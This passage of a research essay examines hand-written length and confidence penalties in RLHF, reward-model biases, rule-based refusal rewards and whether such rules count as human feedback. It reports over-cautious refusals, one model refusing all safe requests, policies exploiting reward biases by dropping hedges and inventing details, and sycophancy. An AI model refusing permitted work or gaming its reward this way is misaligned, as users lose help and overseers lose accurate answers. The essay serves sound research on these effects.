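The second part has good support. Leng and colleagues attached high or low confidence ratings to identical answers, and the reward models they tested consistently preferred the high ratings, even on bad answers. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, including the one in this experiment. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer made the models less accurate at choosing it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.

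But the penalty could have this effect even if confidence didn't affect the reward model's scores. Suppose a hedge takes 20 tokens and the reward model scores the blunt version 0.5 points higher. Dropping the hedge gains 0.5 points without a penalty and 2.1 with λ at 8, of which 1.6 comes from the penalty. In that case, training has cut words because the developer penalized them, whereas the word "substitution" suggests a shift to a second bias in the learned reward. This reading would also explain why confidence didn't rise in the runs without a penalty, although those runs may just have been too short.

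Lamparth and colleagues did not test the mechanism directly. They suggest comparing answers of equal length to the same prompt to measure how much the reward model's score depends on stated confidence. Counting hedges in the answers during training would also help.

Neither version explains the loss of accuracy very well, since dropping "I think" from an answer doesn't make it false. The policy may have learned to invent things. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit that found the same reward model rewarded made-up supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. The auditors warn, though, that a trained policy won't necessarily pick up every such bias.

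Another possibility is that the penalized models declined to answer more often, which would also count as a wrong answer. The researchers consider this unlikely but did not measure it, and a 2025 study they cite makes it harder to dismiss. In that study, Miao and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with the kind of length penalty Singhal and colleagues had used. The win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare the models with unpenalized ones.

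A developer who finds overconfidence can correct for that too. Leng and colleagues did so with another hand-written term:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of r) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer with its confidence rating removed, and the rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 points, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8. In the paper's tests, this adjustment reduced calibration error and kept accuracy about the same. It still assumes that an above-average score means a good answer, and it only applies when the model states its confidence as a number.

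### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes of a correction by whether the true quality of the policy's answers changed and whether any unwanted feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changed | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Substitution |
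| Fell | Overcorrection | Substitution |

The runs with λ at 8 are classed as harmful substitution because confidence rose while TriviaQA accuracy fell. This classification depends on using TriviaQA accuracy to measure true quality. If MMLU were the measure, quality would have stayed the same. The tests also did not compare the chat answers themselves, so we don't know whether users would have preferred the shorter ones.

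The researchers also tested for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, by pushing back on the model's correct answers and counting how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate was 65% before training. After training, it was 58%, 65% and 60% as λ increased, with no clear trend.

One study analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favour agreement. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to keep checking for that effect.

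### What scores on a fixed test set can't show

Developers usually evaluate a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses an artificial example in which every answer has three features, called length, confidence and true quality. The reward model adds them together, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the test set, the features are unrelated to one another. The test set, reward model and correction stay the same while the starting model changes.

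Starting models can differ in what their longer answers are like. One model may ramble when it writes more, while another may add useful detail. Training on a reward that includes length makes both write longer answers, along with whatever tends to accompany length. Removing length from the reward undoes this. With β at 1 and features that follow a normal distribution, the average of each other feature changes by the negative of its correlation with length:

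| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every score on the test set is identical in all four rows, because nothing in the test set depends on the starting model. (The paper uses +0.5 for the correlation with confidence, so confidence falls instead of rising. Its definition of substitution counts a change in either direction, which is broader than the name implies.)

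The theorem shows that a fixed test can fail, but not how often it does. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models of varying quality. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. So test scores help predict policy quality, but reward models with similar scores can still produce quite different policies.

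Rankings on a test set also don't reflect changes of scale. If a correction halves every score, the reward model still ranks every pair the same way, but training behaves as if β had doubled.

The developer can partly get around the theorem if the test answers come from the starting model. Weighting each answer by exp(reward / β), as in the formula for the optimal policy, gives an estimate of what the trained policy would do. The estimate is poor when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, and reward models are most likely to be wrong about those answers.

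### What would be enough

A second theorem gives a test that works. The developer trains one policy with the correction and one without, then compares the true quality of their answers and the average level of every unwanted feature on a list. These measurements are enough to distinguish the outcomes, almost by definition, because they are the same quantities that define the outcomes. Developers can still learn from the theorem what to report.

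Lamparth and colleagues recommend a best-of-N test or a short training run with at least two different starting models. They also recommend reporting length, confidence and sycophancy alongside quality. AlpacaEval and Arena already test a policy's own answers, but neither reports how the policy's other features changed.

Developers train reward models because they have no direct measure of true quality, and any proxy can miss the damage, as MMLU did here. Checking a list of features can miss it too. Even if length, confidence and sycophancy look fine, training may have exploited something that nobody measured. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a clean result only rules out substitution among the listed features.

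### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models and preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that its correction had succeeded.

Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the 30 works. The evidence for two of these, the method from Huang and colleagues and the one from *One Bias After Another*, comes from the re-test of length corrections on five reward models. Twelve others, including ODIN and bias fitting, reported better answers from the trained or selected policy but did not check enough other features. The remaining thirteen, including SimPO, did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting answers were.

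One of the five is open to dispute. Park and colleagues said their DPO length penalty had no significant effect on summaries. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that the drop in win rate at β = 0.05, from about 56% to about 45%, is significant. With 256 samples per policy, the drop is about two and a half standard errors, so they seem to be right about that setting. But Park and colleagues tested several settings, and the largest of several drops is more likely to be due to chance than a drop in a single test.

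The other corrections may have worked despite the missing evidence. Most of these works came out before anyone proposed this standard, and the only full training experiment supporting it used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. A single language model also graded every TriviaQA answer. The survey does show that a side effect like the one in that experiment would have gone unnoticed in all 30.

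### When the penalty falls on reasoning

Developers also penalize the length of a model's reasoning, often to save money. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, tested such a penalty on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which they trained to answer questions about long documents. Another language model judged each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. The benchmark, CL-bench, has 1,899 tasks and gives credit only for answers that meet every criterion.

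Reinforcement learning raised the score from 22.8 to 24.6 but made the model write much more. The model also failed criteria for avoiding made-up content about 2% more often. The researchers suspected that it was adding material to satisfy more criteria, so they tried a length penalty that started at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and grew until the reward reached zero at 16,000.

| Model | CL-bench score | Median reasoning, tokens | Median answer, tokens |
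|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Ordinary reward | 24.6 | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Reward with length penalty | 20.9 | 4,012 | 1,754 |
| Reward with a bonus for meeting every criterion | 22.8 | 14,398 | 2,116 |

With the penalty, the score ended below its level before reinforcement learning. Each score has a sampling error of about 1 point, so the drop from 24.6 is probably real, while the drop below 22.8 could be chance. The researchers suggest that the penalty hurt tasks that need many steps. The median length fell to half the penalty's threshold, so the model cut far more than the penalty required. The model in the last row reasoned the most but scored no better than before, so longer reasoning doesn't help by itself. The paper doesn't report whether the penalty reduced the made-up content.

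A gentler penalty did less damage to Qwen3-4B. Two researchers trained that model with GRPO on 2,400 maths problems, using a form of Arora and Zanette's rule, which compares correct answers to the same problem:

R = accuracy × (1 − α × σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 or 0, and z is the number of standard deviations by which an answer exceeds the average length. When α is below 1, a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. With α at 0.4, the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 problems stayed about the same.

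The model trained with a length penalty took more shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one, it was right 84% of the time, down from 94%. In half of its failures, it had checked whole paragraphs instead of single words. Telling it to think step by step restored the careful method. On some programming tasks, a more heavily penalized version stopped copying code that didn't need to change, although the instructions asked for the complete file. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part needed editing, the model completed the task as before.

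The penalty also made three models more likely to give unexplained refusals to requests involving fraud or deception. Most of these replaced explained refusals, and overall refusal rates changed little. On 100 ordinary chat prompts, a judge found no notable change in confident errors, confusion, tone or amount of information.

One improvement was that the penalized models were more likely to acknowledge in their reasoning that they had relied on a hint. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. An earlier study found the opposite, but it only checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

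### Why reasoning and answers may respond differently

When a program checks the final answer, a model that cuts a necessary step gets the problem wrong and loses the reward. This gives the reasoning some protection on problems like those in training, at least, but the spelling task shows that the protection may not extend to other work. A preference-trained reward model protects a chat answer much less, because it may score a confident mistake above a hedged correct answer. Dropping a useful qualification can then both reduce the length penalty and raise the learned score.

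A hedge such as "I'm not sure" tells the reader how far to trust an answer, but similar words in reasoning can mark a useful check or a change of method, which is why JetBrains exempted its Thinking model's maths from the word penalty. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues warn that simple length penalties can destabilize training and suppress this kind of exploration, and they apply theirs only to correct attempts. In an earlier version of the work, *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* (2025), they reproduced a length reward from the developers of Kimi, a Chinese family of models. Applying it early in training shortened outputs drastically, and the model explored less and performed worse.

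The form of the penalty may matter as much as where it applies. The Qwen3-4B penalty adjusted to each problem, whereas the CL-bench penalty used the same token limits for every task and could cancel the whole reward for a good answer. The penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment subtracted the same amount for every token, whether or not the answer was right. No one has yet tried the same penalty on reasoning and on answers in otherwise identical runs, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the penalty's form from the effect of where it applies.

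## Whether a hand-written reward term counts as human feedback

The rules in these cases act at different points in training and evaluation, and some rest on much more evidence than others.

| Case | Where the rule sits | Who set its strength | Basis for the choice | Preference data also used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: −1 for a missing stopping point | Reward | Researchers | Easier labelling | Yes |
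| Book summaries (2021): judge quality for the length | Labellers' instructions | Researchers wrote it, labellers applied it | Worry that labellers would favour length | Yes |
| Singhal and colleagues: reward for length alone | Whole reward, apart from the KL penalty | Researchers | Test of how far length could go | No |
| Park and colleagues: length term in DPO | Training loss | Researchers | Trials of several values, judged by GPT-4 | Yes |
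| Huang and colleagues: fitted length curve | Reward model's scores | Data set the curve, researchers set γ | Scored answers and RewardBench results | Yes, through the reward models |
| *Olmo 3*: limit on length gaps within pairs | Preference data | Developers | Benchmarks and their own reading | Yes, mostly from language models |
| Arena: style control | Evaluation | Votes set the coefficients, staff chose the features | Users' votes | Yes, but not for training |
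| *DeepSeek-R1*: format bonus for R1-Zero | Reward | Developers | To mark off the reasoning | No |
| Mellum 2: lower reward for "wait" and "hmm" | Reward | Developers | Reading the model's answers | No |
| *How2Everything*: reference length | Reward | Researchers | Wordier answers could score higher | No |

In seven of the ten cases, researchers or developers set the strength of the rule on their own. In the Huang and Arena cases, they set it partly from data. In the book-summary project, the labellers decided how to apply the instruction.

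### The case for calling it reward engineering

Research surveys, like the textbooks, present RLHF as a way to avoid writing rewards by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as learning from people "instead of relying on an engineered reward function". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the method but lists as an advantage that people can communicate goals "without hand-specifying a reward function".

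The cases in the table suggest that RLHF avoids this only in part. The argument has three premises:

1. The training objective combines a learned term with terms that developers wrote by hand.
2. Removing a hand-written term changes the behaviour it targets.
3. Whatever that term settles did not come from the preference data.

If all three hold, developers engineered that behaviour, even if they call the whole process RLHF. This conclusion applies to one behaviour at a time, because a model could learn from labellers which facts belong in a summary but learn its length from a hand-written rule.

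### Learned and hand-written terms in one objective

It is easy to find objectives that combine the two kinds of term. Even the general formula that Casper and colleagues give for training the policy adds a regularizer, such as a KL penalty, to the reward model's score. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, added much more. They worked at OpenAI on how chatbots respond to unsafe requests, and their reward was

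total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a grading language model's estimate of the probability that the answer has some property or belongs to some class of answer. The properties include a short apology, judgmental language and extra content after a refusal. Each w is a weight. The researchers describe the sum as the total reward used in RLHF, so they evidently saw no conflict between that name and the use of rules.

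The KL penalty is a harder case. Developers write it by hand, and nearly every RLHF system has one, so counting it would make the conclusion apply to almost all of them. But developers choose only the penalty's strength and its reference model, and the reference model's training determines which answers the penalty favours. The penalty can still bring in preferences that no labeller expressed. Casper and colleagues point out that a model trained on web text is a convenient starting point rather than a principled one, and that its biases can survive RLHF. The argument is more informative if it covers only terms based on a specific feature of the answer, such as its length or format.

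The argument as stated doesn't cover three cases in the table, because they add nothing to the training objective. Developers used the book-summary instruction and the Olmo 3 filter to shape the preference data, and Arena's style control to shape the reported ranking.

### What happens without the rule

Mu and colleagues ran unusually thorough ablations. For requests the model should firmly refuse, they defined the ideal answer as a brief apology and a statement that it can't help, with no judgmental language or other content. The table shows how often a mid-sized model gave such an answer after PPO.

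| Reward and training data | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model only | 0.0% |
| The same, after supervised training on example refusals | 0.0% |
| Rules added, with small hand-set weights | 2.9% |
| Rules added, with weights ten times larger | 67.5% |
| Rules added, with fitted weights | 76.7% |
| Fitted rules, without the reward model on safety prompts | 74.4% |
| No rules, but human ratings of refusals | 93.8% |

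In the runs without human ratings of refusals, the ideal refusal style depended on the rules. Supervised training on example refusals had brought that style to 56.2%, but reinforcement learning with the helpfulness reward model alone then eliminated it. The rules also needed enough weight, since the small hand-set weights achieved almost nothing.

The exact percentages warrant some caution because the researchers measured refusal style with the same properties and grading model that produced the reward, although they used new prompts and converted the probabilities into yes-or-no labels.

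In the last row, human ratings produced the style more reliably than the rules did, so the fact that a behaviour disappears without a rule doesn't show that feedback couldn't have taught it. But the raters followed detailed guidelines, under which a perfect refusal scored 7 out of 7 and disallowed content scored 1. The researchers had therefore defined a good refusal in both cases, and with human ratings they used labellers to convey that definition. In a separate human evaluation of larger models, the one trained on human ratings refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the one trained with rules.

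Length rules pass this test too. Without its length reward, the larger *How2Everything* model wrote answers 53% longer than the references.

### Developers' own reading as feedback

The premise that a rule's content did not come from feedback is the most open to dispute, because developers often write a rule after reading what a model produces. JetBrains compiled its word list after finding hesitations in the model's answers, and the Olmo 3 developers relied partly on "vibe tests". In both cases people reacted to a model's output, which is what "human feedback" means in ordinary speech. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the objective in RLHF as "iteratively refined by the human in the loop", and count corrections and comments in plain language as types of feedback.

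Their survey, however, covers methods that learn a reward model and treat human feedback as "the only source of truth about the objective". A developer who sets a coefficient in the reward specifies part of the objective directly, so no model has to infer it from examples. It seems reasonable to distinguish engineering from learning on this basis, even though both involve people.

The number of people involved also matters, since a handful of developers may settle a length penalty, while preference datasets usually draw on more people. The difference is one of degree, because developers also choose the labellers. A survey by Casper and colleagues reports that OpenAI selected labellers partly for their agreement with researchers, and that about half of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. The survey calls the choice of instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice". Still, labelling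 leaves a record of disagreement, and the survey cites agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three well-known projects. The coefficient of a length penalty doesn't show whether the team that chose it was divided.

A hand-written rule can be easier to inspect than a reward model, provided the developer publishes it. Anyone can read a penalty of 0.01 per token and object to it, whereas a learned preference for length can't be read directly from a network's weights. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that an organization building on RLHF has to answer for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them.

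Researchers have proposed ways to publish such choices. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes a document that would let designers and regulators evaluate what a system optimizes. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) develop the idea into a record that includes the reasons for design choices and that developers keep updating after release. They wrote an example for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

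Casper and colleagues' disclosure list for RLHF covers how the developer selected labellers, what kind of feedback they gave, what loss trained the reward model and how the developer evaluated the results. It has no item for terms added to the reward afterwards, although the accompanying text mentions the proposal to report reward components. A company could therefore disclose everything on the list and leave out its length penalty. The rules in the table are public mainly because their developers chose to describe them, but OpenAI didn't publish the calculation behind its Nerdy style reward.

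### Coefficients tuned to people's choices

Human judgements sometimes help set the numbers used in a length or style adjustment. For example, WildBench's developers tuned their length threshold to Arena's ratings, and Arena fitted its style coefficients to users' votes.

 

People influenced the coefficient in cases like these. But Arena's votes only measured the preference for length, and its staff decided to remove that preference from the ranking. The human ratings hardly constrained the choice for WildBench, which matched them almost as well without the rule.

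It also matters whose judgements the tuning data contain. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights of their rules to pairs of answers by minimizing

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

The loss reaches zero once the better answer's total reward is at least 1 point higher. If the helpfulness reward model gives 2.0 to an answer with disallowed content and 0.5 to a correct refusal, the rules must add at least 2.5 points more to the refusal than to the other answer. The fitted weights therefore depend on how much higher the reward model scores the worse answer.

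This method learns from comparisons, but they were decided by rules the researchers wrote rather than by human raters. A language model wrote the answers being compared, four for each of about 6,700 prompts. The only people involved were the researchers, who labelled 518 answers to tune the grading prompts. The fitting procedure found the weights needed to enforce a ranking the researchers had already chosen.

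### What labellers would say on reflection

A rule might also bring the reward closer to what labellers really want. Mu and colleagues describe labellers who, when judging responses to messages about self-harm, favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users in other regions. Those labellers would almost certainly accept a correction.

Agreement is less likely for length and style. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* welcomes the length corrections in AlpacaEval and WildBench because they reduce the incentive to win by being chatty. But it also calls style "a never-ending source of human value" and says style is intertwined with the information itself. A labeller could hold both views and want only part of the length preference removed.

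A developer can ask labellers to reconsider a choice instead of guessing what they would say. Labellers could see a pair again with the word counts, or with the repeated material marked, and say whether they still prefer the longer answer. The book-summary instruction came close to this by asking labellers to allow for length before they chose. Without such a step, a length penalty is the developer's prediction of what labellers would say, which may be right but isn't feedback from them.

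### Why comparisons alone can't settle which features count

In an ideal case, preference data alone determine what the policy should do, without these judgements. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes this case, in which the evaluators see everything relevant, their choices follow the logistic formula used for reward models, and there are unlimited comparisons. The comparisons then fix the value of every outcome up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the best policy.

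This fits with the finding in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) that several reward functions can explain the same data equally well, however much data there is. Some differences between those functions, like that constant, don't affect the policy.

With real datasets, the remaining differences do matter. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model, changing only the random seed, then trained five reward models from each copy, again changing only the seed. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries. At the largest of three model sizes, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries,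 they disagreed more than half the time. All the models were trained on the same comparisons, so those comparisons did not determine which of many good-looking summaries should score highest.

Averaging several reward models helped, but it didn't remove errors they all shared. Policies trained for summary quality still wrote summaries that were too long.

Knowing exactly which answers labellers prefer is not enough to know why they prefer them. In the earlier example, 65% of labellers prefer a 300-token answer to a 100-token one, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.6. That gap could come from useful content, a liking for length, or both. The last column shows how often the optimal policy would give the long answer, with β at 0.5, if a correction removed only the liking for length.

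| Gap due to content | Gap due to liking length | Predicted vote for the long answer | Long answer's share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 65% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 65% | 60% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 65% | 50% |

All three explanations fit the votes equally well, and they call for different corrections. Collecting more votes on the same pairs wouldn't help distinguish them. Ferrara and colleagues proved that, in their model of annotators, it's impossible to tell from votes alone whether a preference everyone shares is a bias.

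Longer responses usually contain more information, so comparing responses that differ only in length could show how much labellers like length for its own sake. It would not show whether that preference should count, since some readers may find a slower explanation easier to follow.

Lamparth and colleagues face the same problem when they define a spurious feature as one that adds no information about true quality once you know the prompt and the other features on a chosen list. Length could therefore be spurious if the list includes informativeness and relevant if it doesn't. They acknowledge that choosing to correct for a feature means declaring it spurious, whether or not the data can confirm that.

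### Two removal tests

Training the model once without the hand-written rule and once without the preference data can show where a particular behaviour came from. If the behaviour disappears without the rule but survives without the data, developers engineered it. If the reverse happens, the model learned it from the preferences. A behaviour that needs both has a mixed origin, and one that survives in both runs may come from the starting model.

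Mu and colleagues came close to running both tests. Use of the ideal refusal style fell from 76.7% to 0.0% without the rules, but only to 74.4% without the reward model's score on safety prompts, a difference within the margin of error, so by this standard the style was engineered. This isn't surprising, because the helpfulness comparisons contained no unsafe requests and could hardly have taught the model how to refuse them.

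For the other cases, some of the answers are predictions rather than results.

| Case and behaviour | Without the rule | Without the preference data | Does "RLHF" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed −1: a newline in the required window | Probably disappears | Probably stays | Not for this behaviour |
| Length-only reward: a higher win rate | Disappears | Stays, as the run used none | No |
| Fitted length curve: shorter answers | Disappears | Disappears | In part |
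| Labeller instructions: no preference for length | Unknown | Disappears | Yes |
| Format bonus for R1-Zero: reasoning inside tags | Probably weakens | Stays, as the run used none | No |

If every summary with a newline in the window scored 0 instead of receiving a learned score, the 1-point gap from the fixed −1 would still push the policy strongly towards obeying the rule. Without the rule, the reward model would give little reliable guidance about the window, because it was never trained on a summary outside it. Labellers' choices, however, taught the policy to copy whole sentences, and the rule played no obvious part in that.

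The length-only run tests ordinary RLHF with the preference data removed from the reward. The gain over the starting model was about the same, although the KL penalty was necessary on two of the three datasets. The preference data therefore weren't needed for a gain of that size, but this doesn't show that they had no effect in the ordinary runs, where the learned reward, rather than a hand-written one, made the answers longer.

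When Huang and colleagues turned the correction off, the trained model's answers were 29% longer. But the correction is a curve fitted to the scores of reward models trained on preferences, so it depends on preference data too.

Both tests count researchers' decisions as learned when those decisions act through the preference data. Instructions to labellers, for instance, work only through the labellers' choices, so their effects disappear when the preference data is removed and count as learned, even if the labellers did exactly what the researchers told them. In another example, the first model that Mu and colleagues trained on their own human ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation, because too few of the comparisons for safe requests included a refusal as the worse answer. The researchers fixed this by hand, inserting refusals from a list of about 50 into those comparisons.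 Under both tests, the improvement would count as learned from preference data, although the researchers had added the refusals themselves.

### Where the name fits

Casper and colleagues define RLHF as a combination of collecting feedback, training a reward model and optimizing a policy. A run that adds a hand-written length penalty to a learned reward still has all three parts, so the term describes the run as a whole, though it explains less well why the answers are short. Kaufmann and colleagues set a stricter scope for their survey, which would exclude such a run because human feedback isn't the only source of the objective. They acknowledge that researchers don't agree on the definitions.

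Writers agree more about rewards that use no preference data. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, classifies DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and format rules as automated feedback, separate from human feedback. Lambert likewise treats reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and RLHF as different stages of post-training. On either account, R1-Zero's format bonus and Mellum 2's word penalty aren't human feedback, although people wrote both rules.

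Preference data may not be human feedback either. Interconnects reported in 2024 that most of the popular datasets for this kind of training relied on a model such as GPT-4 to pick the better answer. DeepSeek used its own V3 model to judge the pairs for R1's helpfulness reward. Removing the length rule from such a run would leave a reward learned from another language model's preferences rather than from those of labellers.
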